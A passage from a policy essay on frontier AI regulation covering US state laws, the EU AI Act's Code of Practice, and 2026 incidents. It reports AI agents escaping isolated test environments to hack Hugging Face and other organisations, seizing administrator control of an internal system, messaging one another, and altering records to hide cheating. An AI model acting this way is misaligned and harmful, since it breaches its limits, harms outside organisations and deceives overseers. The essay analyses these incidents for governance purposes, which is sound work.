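OpenAI cannot change these promises just by publishing a new version with a justification, as it could with a framework, because it made them to a public official in return for something it badly wanted. But the promises leave technical judgments to people inside OpenAI, so an outsider would struggle to prove that the committee had been too lenient. The method is also hard to repeat, because Bonta's leverage came from a charity changing its structure, and most of OpenAI's competitors have no charitable assets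 for him to protect.

### Could Washington override the states?

The federal government could still undo all three state laws. In December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. An executive order cannot repeal state statutes, but Congress can override them, and a draft bill called the Great American AI Act would do so. Congress has not enacted it.

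California's legislators wrote SB 53 so that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it. Even without pre-emption, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if it is at least roughly as strict. Governor Gavin Newsom's signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, presented the law as a model for others "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

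Companies would prefer one set of rules to fifty, and CSIS suggests that the state laws could serve as a blueprint for a national law. Altman called for federal regulation on the day Fortune reported the September complaint. The disagreement is mostly over what a national law should contain. If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode the other state laws, it could remove New York's power to add requirements and cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes using SB 53 as the national law and quotes Newsom's own verdict that it "does a little, not enough".

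Until Congress acts, the states set the national rules. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state laws as "essentially a national framework" because developers of leading models do business across the country.

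## How does the European Union's code for general-purpose AI bind companies?

The EU Code of Practice binds companies indirectly. The AI Act sets the duties, and following the code is one way for a company to show that it has met them. The European Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking the code, but the company loses its easiest proof that it has obeyed the Act. A breach of the Act can bring a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the smallest company that SB 53's penalty clause covers, that is at least fifteen times the Californian maximum for one violation.

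The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The first test of those powers concerns AI agents that hacked outside organisations that summer. The outcome may depend on whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

### The duties and the ways to meet them

Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model, give technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

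Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer's revenue makes no difference. The developer must:

- test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
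- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The Act says little more than that about how to do any of this. Article 56 leaves the detail to codes of practice. The idea seems to have come from a paper of November 2023, in which the French, German and Italian governments opposed untested rules for such models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. A company now has two ways to show that it complies, and the Act provides for two more:

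| Route | Who writes the rules | Legal effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Independent experts, after consultation | Helps a signatory to show compliance | In use |
| Alternative means | The company | The company must satisfy the Commission that its methods are adequate | Open to any company that does not sign |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The Commission presumes that a company following it complies | None for these duties |
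| Common rules | The Commission | Replace a missing or inadequate code | Unused |

A harmonised standard would give companies more protection than the code does, because the Commission would have to show that a company following the standard had nevertheless broken the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states at the outset that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) explains that the code is meant to help companies while outside bodies develop the standards.

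Signing still has practical advantages. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It has also said that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and that it may consider those commitments when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign must explain its own methods to the AI Office and can expect more questions. Its position resembles that of an English official who must "have regard to" guidance but may depart from it for good reasons.

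Until July 2026 the Commission could also approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act never explained the phrase, but on one reading the code would have become the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated 8 July, replaced the paragraph granting this power with one that omits it. The EU gave up its most direct means of extending the code to all companies less than a month before enforcement began.

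Article 56(9) still lets the Commission impose common rules, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission can do so if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. But the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have already confirmed that the code is adequate, so the AI Office would first have to reach a different view.

### Drafting by outsiders

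The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code, whereas the Home Office wrote the PACE codes itself. Nine of the experts wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the duties in Article 55. They included Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024 and received 427 responses to a public consultation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting that September. AI companies, academics, civil society groups and businesses that use the models could comment on each draft, and the chairs held separate workshops for AI companies.

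The first draft, published in November 2024, had 36 pages. The second, published five weeks later, had 66 and added "key performance indicators" for judging whether a company had kept its commitments. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver and her fellow chairs (2025) explained that they had concentrated on refining the content and had not made all the parts fit together. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, contained 16 commitments for models with systemic risk. The final version, published on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline, has ten such commitments and no performance indicators.

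Companies complained mainly that the code required more than the Act did. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said it contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned about slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

Civil society groups objected that the third draft made it optional to consider some risks, including large-scale discrimination. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested, and the critics won a partial concession. The final chapter requires a company to consider risks to fundamental rights when identifying the systemic risks its model poses. Only four risks are compulsory for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework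 uses essentially the same four categories.

The loss of the indicators probably matters more for enforcement. The Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure had wanted rules whose breach anyone could demonstrate, and the indicators would have moved the code in that direction. Instead, the final chapter often uses words like "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art" to describe the measures it requires. Those words will stay useful longer than a list of tests from 2025, but a company and the AI Office can easily disagree about what they require. Under the chapter, such doubts are resolved by interpreting every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. SB 53 has no such rule for interpreting a company's framework.

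### Who signed

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Pleias, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

The first two rows come from the European Commission, which adds names as it confirms signatures. Many of the 21 full signatories are small companies for which only the transparency and copyright chapters are likely to matter. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

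xAI called the copyright provisions an over-reach and said other parts of the code would harm innovation. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta must do the same for all its duties. Neither company has escaped the Act, but the AI Office will have to assess methods that the companies chose for themselves.

### What a signatory must do

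Each signatory writes its own safety framework, as in California, but the Safety and Security chapter prescribes more of the contents. The framework must state how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards each level of risk requires, and who is responsible. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The main steps have deadlines:

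| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| At least two weeks before releasing the model, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission about it | Confirms the framework |
| Within five business days of confirming the framework | Gives the AI Office the unredacted text |
| Throughout the model's development and use | Runs lighter tests at points fixed in advance, such as a set amount of training |
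| Before release | Completes a full risk assessment and a report on the model |
| At least every 12 months after release | Reviews whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it |

Signatories must send their report on the model to the AI Office. It must contain all the test results that bear on systemic risk, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. This is closer to an English interview tape than anything in SB 53, because the regulator can look at some of the raw material instead of having to rely on the company's summary. The public sees less, since signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

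The AI Office receives a company's framework but does not have to approve it before the company releases a model. Braithwaite's proposal for enforced self-regulation included an approval stage, so the code does not go as far. An official who reads a weak framework can still question the company about it.

Before releasing a model, a company must normally have both its own staff and independent experts test it. The company can skip the independent testing if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for experts and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

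After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any record of the model's reasoning. The company chooses the evaluators but must publish its criteria. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings for no more than 30 business days, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of its risk report. These duties do not apply if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed.

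### From Anthropic's promise to a common rule

Much of the chapter resembles what companies had already promised. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with leading companies' voluntary commitments and practices. The Royal Commission had similarly based its custody record on forms that police forces already used.

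The promise to stop is an example. Until February 2026 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under Measure 4.2 of the chapter, a signatory will "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model before going on, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model if necessary.

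The code makes that promise firmer in several ways:

- **Thresholds.** For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not reached.
- **Safety margin.** The company must allow for tests that miss a model's abilities and for safeguards that fail. The margin must be "appropriate", but the code gives no number like the sixfold one that Anthropic dropped.
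- **Reasons.** The company must give the AI Office a detailed justification for proceeding and say what would make that justification fail.
- **Changes.** Anthropic could withdraw its own promise by publishing a new policy. It cannot rewrite the code, although it could leave it and lose the benefits of signing.

Measure 4.2 makes no exception for competition. Anthropic remains a signatory to the code, although its own current policy obliges it to delay only in two situations that depend on what its competitors are doing. On paper, the company has therefore promised the EU more than it promises the public in that policy.

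How much the code requires of a company depends partly on which risks count as "acceptable", and each company sets its own criteria for that. Anthropic might argue that a risk is acceptable if its competitors would create the same risk anyway. Measure 4.2 does not rule out this argument, though the AI Office could decide that it does not satisfy the Act.

### Reporting incidents

The chapter's deadlines for a first report run from when the company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly:

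| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. Unlike SB 53, the code covers the theft of a model even if nobody is hurt.

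### The first enforcement test

Before the AI Office had the power to punish companies, OpenAI notified the EU under the Act that its agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to coverage linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported that on 31 July, two days before enforcement began, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks.

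The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office called the document a "simple request". Under the amended Act's rules on AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the AI Office can fine it for a misleading reply.

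On 9 October the Commission convened its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss models escaping control. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the panel that the first requests had gone to the developers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that one question was whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

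Five days later, Virkkunen announced in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". She named no companies, but Euronews identified OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Euronews also reported that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies supplied voluntarily to be insufficient. In California, by contrast, the public still does not know whether the Attorney General has examined OpenAI's compliance with SB 53.

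The Commission then asked both companies for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had announced no formal investigation by 6 December.

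### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market. This broadly worded exclusion lets researchers build and test a model without first meeting rules meant for products. Both companies' agents broke out during tests, and lawyers told Euronews that the Act might not apply (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

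The Commission could, for example, point to Article 55, which requires developers to deal with systemic risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its release and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. A court would have to reconcile the two articles, and it might decide that the duty covers only development that continues once a model is on the market.

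Under Article 2, the exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The argument that this exception applies here looks weak. The agents did reach real computer systems, but the Act defines such testing as a trial that someone deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and neither company planned to attack outsiders.

The code helps the Commission somewhat, because signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic accept that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including "development that occurs before and after" its release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities the Act excludes, and the Commission can fine companies only under the Act.

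The Commission would have a stronger case over models that the companies have released. The exclusion does not cover tests on a model that is already on the market. If a company releases a model after it has escaped in a test, the company's risk assessment must account for the escape, and the AI Office can ask whether it did. Bloomberg's sources suggested a bolder argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. To make either case, the Commission needs to know which models were involved and when each went on the market.

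### What the AI Office can do next

If the Commission proceeds, it can demand access to a model to test it, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

These powers require technical staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people at the office work on AI safety. METR's small team took eleven weeks to examine one question at one company. An open letter from three civil society groups, summarised by Uuk, urges EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties still depend on what companies say about themselves.

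Under Article 93, a company under investigation can offer to take particular measures against a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter without a fine. The July amendment created a similar procedure for AI systems that companies build on their own models. Like a safety framework, such a promise would start as the company's own wording, but the company could not change it by publishing a new version. California's Attorney General obtained similar promises from OpenAI because he supervised its charitable assets, but the Commission can seek them from any developer of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the code.

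## Have the AI incidents of 2026 done what the Confait case did?

The AI incidents have not yet done what the Confait case did. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, models that work through tasks on their own, had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests. The incidents have led to Senate inquiries, a lawsuit by California and a voluntary accord at the White House, but apparently to no new binding rules in the United States. But less than five months have passed since the disclosures. Five months after the Court of Appeal quashed the Confait convictions, Sir Henry Fisher had only recently begun his inquiry.

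It is fairer to compare today's conditions with those that led from the Confait case to PACE. Some of those conditions are now present, but no independent inquiry has decided whether OpenAI broke any rules, and nobody has the job of designing better ones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) said that it had left off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and that the tests ran in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The models escaped this environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test.

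In a later technical report, OpenAI gave these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents start leaving messages for one another, and some reach the internet. An internal team notices both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal system, and switch it off |
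| 7 July | The cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intruder |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to connect its own agents with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. The California Attorney General says hundreds of agents carried out the attack over about two and a half days. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

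Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the company's announcement that an AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end". At that point, nobody had identified whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while following up the new alarm, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details and asked the company about them. Hugging Face had been investigating the theft of the same details.

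OpenAI wrote in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That description is generous, because the alarm on 19 July came six days after the break-in ended, and OpenAI did not at first connect the two.

OpenAI's staff had earlier chances to prevent this, and the company accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand in early July what the agents' messages to one another meant.

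### Anthropic checks its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start looking for similar cases on 23 July, and it stopped all its cyber tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs involved three organisations and three models, and the earliest dated from April.

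In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained a company's login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It carried on even though its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the company as real. Another model, Mythos 5, put malicious software online for about an hour, during which 15 real machines ran it. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

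Anthropic thinks these incidents were quite different from OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents forced their way out of an isolated environment, while Anthropic's had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic had also told its models that they were in a simulation. It therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

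That is a reasonable distinction, but Anthropic's record on detection was arguably worse than OpenAI's. Neither Anthropic nor the first two organisations it reached had noticed anything, in some cases for around three months. If Hugging Face had been less alert, the public might still not know about any of these incidents.

### Why SB 53 did not apply

OpenAI's loss of control over its agents did not trigger SB 53's reporting rule, because the agents hurt nobody. The damage at Hugging Face also fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

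The law's rule on models that deceive their developers came closer to applying. OpenAI's investigators found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating. The exception for tests meant to provoke deception would probably not apply, because these tests measured hacking. The deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk, and arguably it did, since a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision is one of the dangers the law lists. But according to Pho, the state considered the hack to fall below the reporting threshold.

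The law's other duties didn't help much either. A developer has to publish a safety report when it releases a model, but the research model behind most of the activity was never going to be released. The Attorney General can seek a fine if a company departs from its safety framework, but he would have to find a promise in the framework that the company had broken by containing a test badly. OpenAI therefore told Californians about the incident voluntarily, although it had a duty to notify the EU.

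On 21 August OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

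OpenAI had reasons beyond embarrassment to ask for regulation. It hopes that states will adopt compatible rules that later become a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, also saw a commercial motive. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the cost of extra monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he added that the rules might be needed anyway. SB 53 weakens his commercial argument because it already exempts smaller companies from its main duties.

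The wording OpenAI proposed would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own system a week earlier, because the takeover affected no third party. Yet the takeover was the warning a regulator would most have wanted to hear about.

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and the legislature does not appear to have acted on it. In November, Ziosi and her co-authors still listed better reporting of serious incidents to the government as something California needed to achieve.

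### Letters, a subpoena and a lawsuit

State attorneys general acted first. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026), Brenna Bird, and her counterparts in 14 other states, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They cited Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 hostile actions by the agents and noted that the company had reported the attack to the FBI before OpenAI knew it was responsible. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers, and warned that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. They also asked it to stop all tests of this kind until it could show that it ran them safely.

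Congress followed in September. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to Altman on 9 September. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to answer, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026). Hawley said it was reckless of the company to keep testing after it detected the agents' behaviour. Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate requests for information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

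California's response has gone furthest. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. In the complaint, the California Attorney General makes several main allegations:

- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight.
- It misled customers and the public by assuring them that such tests took place under strict control.
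- It did not follow its own internal policies.
- It obstructed the state's investigation, answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He mentions later discoveries of similar attacks, including some on foreign government databases that held health information. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without a description of each case, since it could include anything from a brief lapse to a serious intrusion. In late July OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, but its review was still under way.

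OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office.

Bonta based the case on California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which long predate frontier AI. But much of it concerns whether a company's statements about safety are true and whether it follows its own rules, which SB 53 was meant to police. Bonta wants civil penalties and a court order. If he wins, a judge could require OpenAI to adopt particular safeguards, but the order would not bind its competitors.

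### The White House accord

On 29 September, at about the time Bonta served his subpoena, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a set of voluntary standards. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google were at the meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports three main elements:

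| Subject | What the companies or the President said | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Zuckerberg said the companies would develop "robust internal controls". They also agreed to work to stop their tools hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways" | What counts as robust |
| Audits | Independent auditors will help assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended | What happens if an auditor finds that they don't |
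| Oversight | Trump was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety | Whether it would exist, who would sit on it and what powers it would have |

CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes the accord as voluntary. Trump compared it to a constitution, but the reported terms include no penalty for a company that breaks it. Legally, it is a public pledge, like the one AI developers made in Seoul in 2024.

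The accord could still have some indirect legal effect. If a company publicly promises to control its agents and then does not, a state attorney general has another statement to call misleading. Bonta's lawsuit already uses OpenAI's earlier assurances this way. The accord therefore adds most to a company's legal risk in states whose officials are willing to sue.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September suggests that the public wanted more. Seventy-three per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 per cent said slowing AI development would be good. The Next Web reports that 1,134 people in the industry also asked the US government in July for a way to slow the AI race. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development.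 Among the official responses, the 15 states' demand that OpenAI stop its most aggressive hacking tests came closest to an outright ban.

### The five conditions in 2026

The 2026 incidents mostly lack the first condition in the English record, which was named victims with someone to speak for them. The public could picture a boy of 14 signing a confession in the middle of the night, but a software company whose code was stolen is much less moving. Anthropic has not named the three organisations its models entered. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called in August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such attacks. But Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that he had also praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, and he is hardly campaigning against OpenAI as Christopher Price campaigned against the Home Office. This may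 not matter much, since the English evidence for the importance of victims was fairly weak.

It is disputed whether there has been an authoritative finding that someone broke the rules. The facts came out far faster than in the Confait case, largely because the companies published them. OpenAI also brought in two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the incident, but their task was to examine how the models behaved, whereas Fisher's most useful findings concerned how the police behaved. Bonta has accused OpenAI of ignoring its own policies, but a plaintiff's accusation carries less weight than a judge's finding. A trial could produce such a finding, though a settlement might leave the question permanently unresolved.

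Fisher could also compare what officers had done with specific rules. The state already holds that SB 53 did not require the Hugging Face attack to be reported, so a future inquiry may find it easier to show that the rules were inadequate than that OpenAI broke them. Inadequate rules would still be an argument for reform, but a less dramatic one. As in the Confait case, there are no obvious villains. The employees who let the test continue on 27 June seem to have made a routine decision, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's culture made such decisions predictable.

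Nobody is doing the work of the Royal Commission. Trump's proposed board would police AI companies rather than design a system of rules. California comes closer, because it has to review its definitions every year and can draw on expert advice. Ziosi's report, which runs from broad principles to detailed questions of implementation, is the kind of work a commission would need. Since working on it, one of the writers has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports. This is no criticism of the report, but it shows how hard it would be to find independent members for a commission, because few people know the subject well and AI companies employ many of them.

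The prospect of a bargain is better. The English police accepted new safeguards along with clearer powers. AI companies already have nearly all the freedom they could want, so legislators have no new powers to offer them. Legislators can instead offer a single national law in place of differing state laws, and an assurance that competitors will bear the same costs. The companies seem to value both. OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive federal bill, and OpenAI asked for tougher rules in California while its own tests were under investigation.

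That leaves legislative time and votes, which are lacking in Washington and uncertain in the states. By mid-November the federal bill had not passed, despite the companies' support. In August Lehane thought the new Congress might act early in 2027. The President has preferred a voluntary approach and has tried to stop states from acting alone. State legislatures can move faster, as California, New York and Illinois have shown, but Congress may override their laws.

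The accord could also reduce the pressure for a law by letting politicians say they have responded. The British government took a similar interim step in 1978, when it reissued the Judges' Rules, but the question of a law stayed open because the Royal Commission was already at work. No comparable body is due to report after the White House accord.

### Before a disaster or after one?

Some people think it is a mistake to wait for conditions like these. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier and tougher bill, SB 1047. The general argument against waiting is strong. England reformed in response to scandals, so people had to suffer first, and Timothy Evans was dead before anyone in authority doubted his conviction. The July incidents did limited damage, but a more capable model that escaped with a more harmful aim might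 leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented these incidents. Its shutdown requirement would have added little, because OpenAI could already stop its tests. OpenAI did not understand what was happening in early July, and it stopped the tests soon after it did. SB 1047 would also have required developers to test some models for safety before releasing them, but OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

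SB 53 was made before a disaster, and it shows the risk of guessing what one will look like. Its drafters pictured mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, so the first serious escapes fell below its thresholds. Ziosi and her co-authors call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they act too late.

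Others worry more about laws made hastily during a scandal. The events of August partly support this worry. The 15 attorneys general wanted OpenAI to stop the tests that show how dangerous a model is, at least until it could prove the tests were safe. If every developer stopped, companies might release models without knowing what the models could do. OpenAI's proposal was more careful, but its definition of a serious incident closely matched the one OpenAI had just caused. A legislature that adopted the proposal within ten days would have had little time to consider how the next incident might differ.

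PACE avoided that fault. Parliament passed it nine years after the Court of Appeal quashed the Confait convictions, and could draw on a Royal Commission's research and the lessons of one failed bill. The delay had a drawback, because the police kept questioning suspects under the Judges' Rules throughout. A similar delay in AI would probably be much more dangerous, since models as capable as the one that broke into Hugging Face will not stay rare for nine years.

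Both objections apply less to a duty to report escapes than to most rules. Legislators can write one without predicting which safeguards will work or how much harm the next incident will do. Without such a duty, officials will learn of an escape only if the company decides to tell them or the victim notices, and at least two of the organisations that Claude entered did not notice.

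## How could a binding AI code be drafted and enforced?

A binding AI code could borrow most of its drafting from PACE, with firm duties in an Act, procedures in a code, and a public body that can revise the code without waiting for the legislature. Enforcement is harder to borrow. Courts can penalise the police for a breach by refusing evidence that detectives need them to accept. An AI company doesn't need a court's approval to release a model, so a legislature would have to find something else the company needs from the state and make it conditional on following the code.

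### Why regulate the planning?

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. A regulator can prescribe a method, limit the harm, or make the company study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them. Prescribing a method works when companies are alike and their technology is stable, and limiting the harm works when officials can measure it cheaply. Where neither condition holds, there is a good case for requiring a plan.

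The main example is food. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Under rules issued in 1996, processors must identify the points where they can control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor them, and record what they do when a limit is exceeded. Frontier AI seems to fit the same conditions, because its methods change within months and nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened.

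A company may still plan badly or ignore its plan. Coglianese and Lazer treat planning and carrying out the plan as two decisions. Planning costs the company C. Once it has planned, it learns M, its own gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if doing so costs more than it saves. P₁ is the expected penalty for not planning, and P₂ is the expected penalty for planning but not carrying out the plan.

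- The company carries out its plan if M is greater than −P₂. In other words, it accepts a loss only if the penalty would be larger.
- It makes a plan in the first place if E − C is greater than −P₁, where E is what it expects to gain or lose later, penalties included.

Sometimes P₁ is enough. Massachusetts makes factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but does not make them carry out the plans. About 80 per cent of the facilities in one survey carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because many of the projects saved money. AI companies will often lack that incentive, since a test may show that they should delay a profitable release, so they need both penalties.

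In the model, a company also has a reason to plan less if the state penalises only broken plans, because planning might reveal expensive measures that it would then have to take. SB 53 penalises a missing framework as well as a broken one, but a company can avoid both penalties by writing a vague framework. The remedy is to set a minimum standard for the plan.

### Act, code or guidance?

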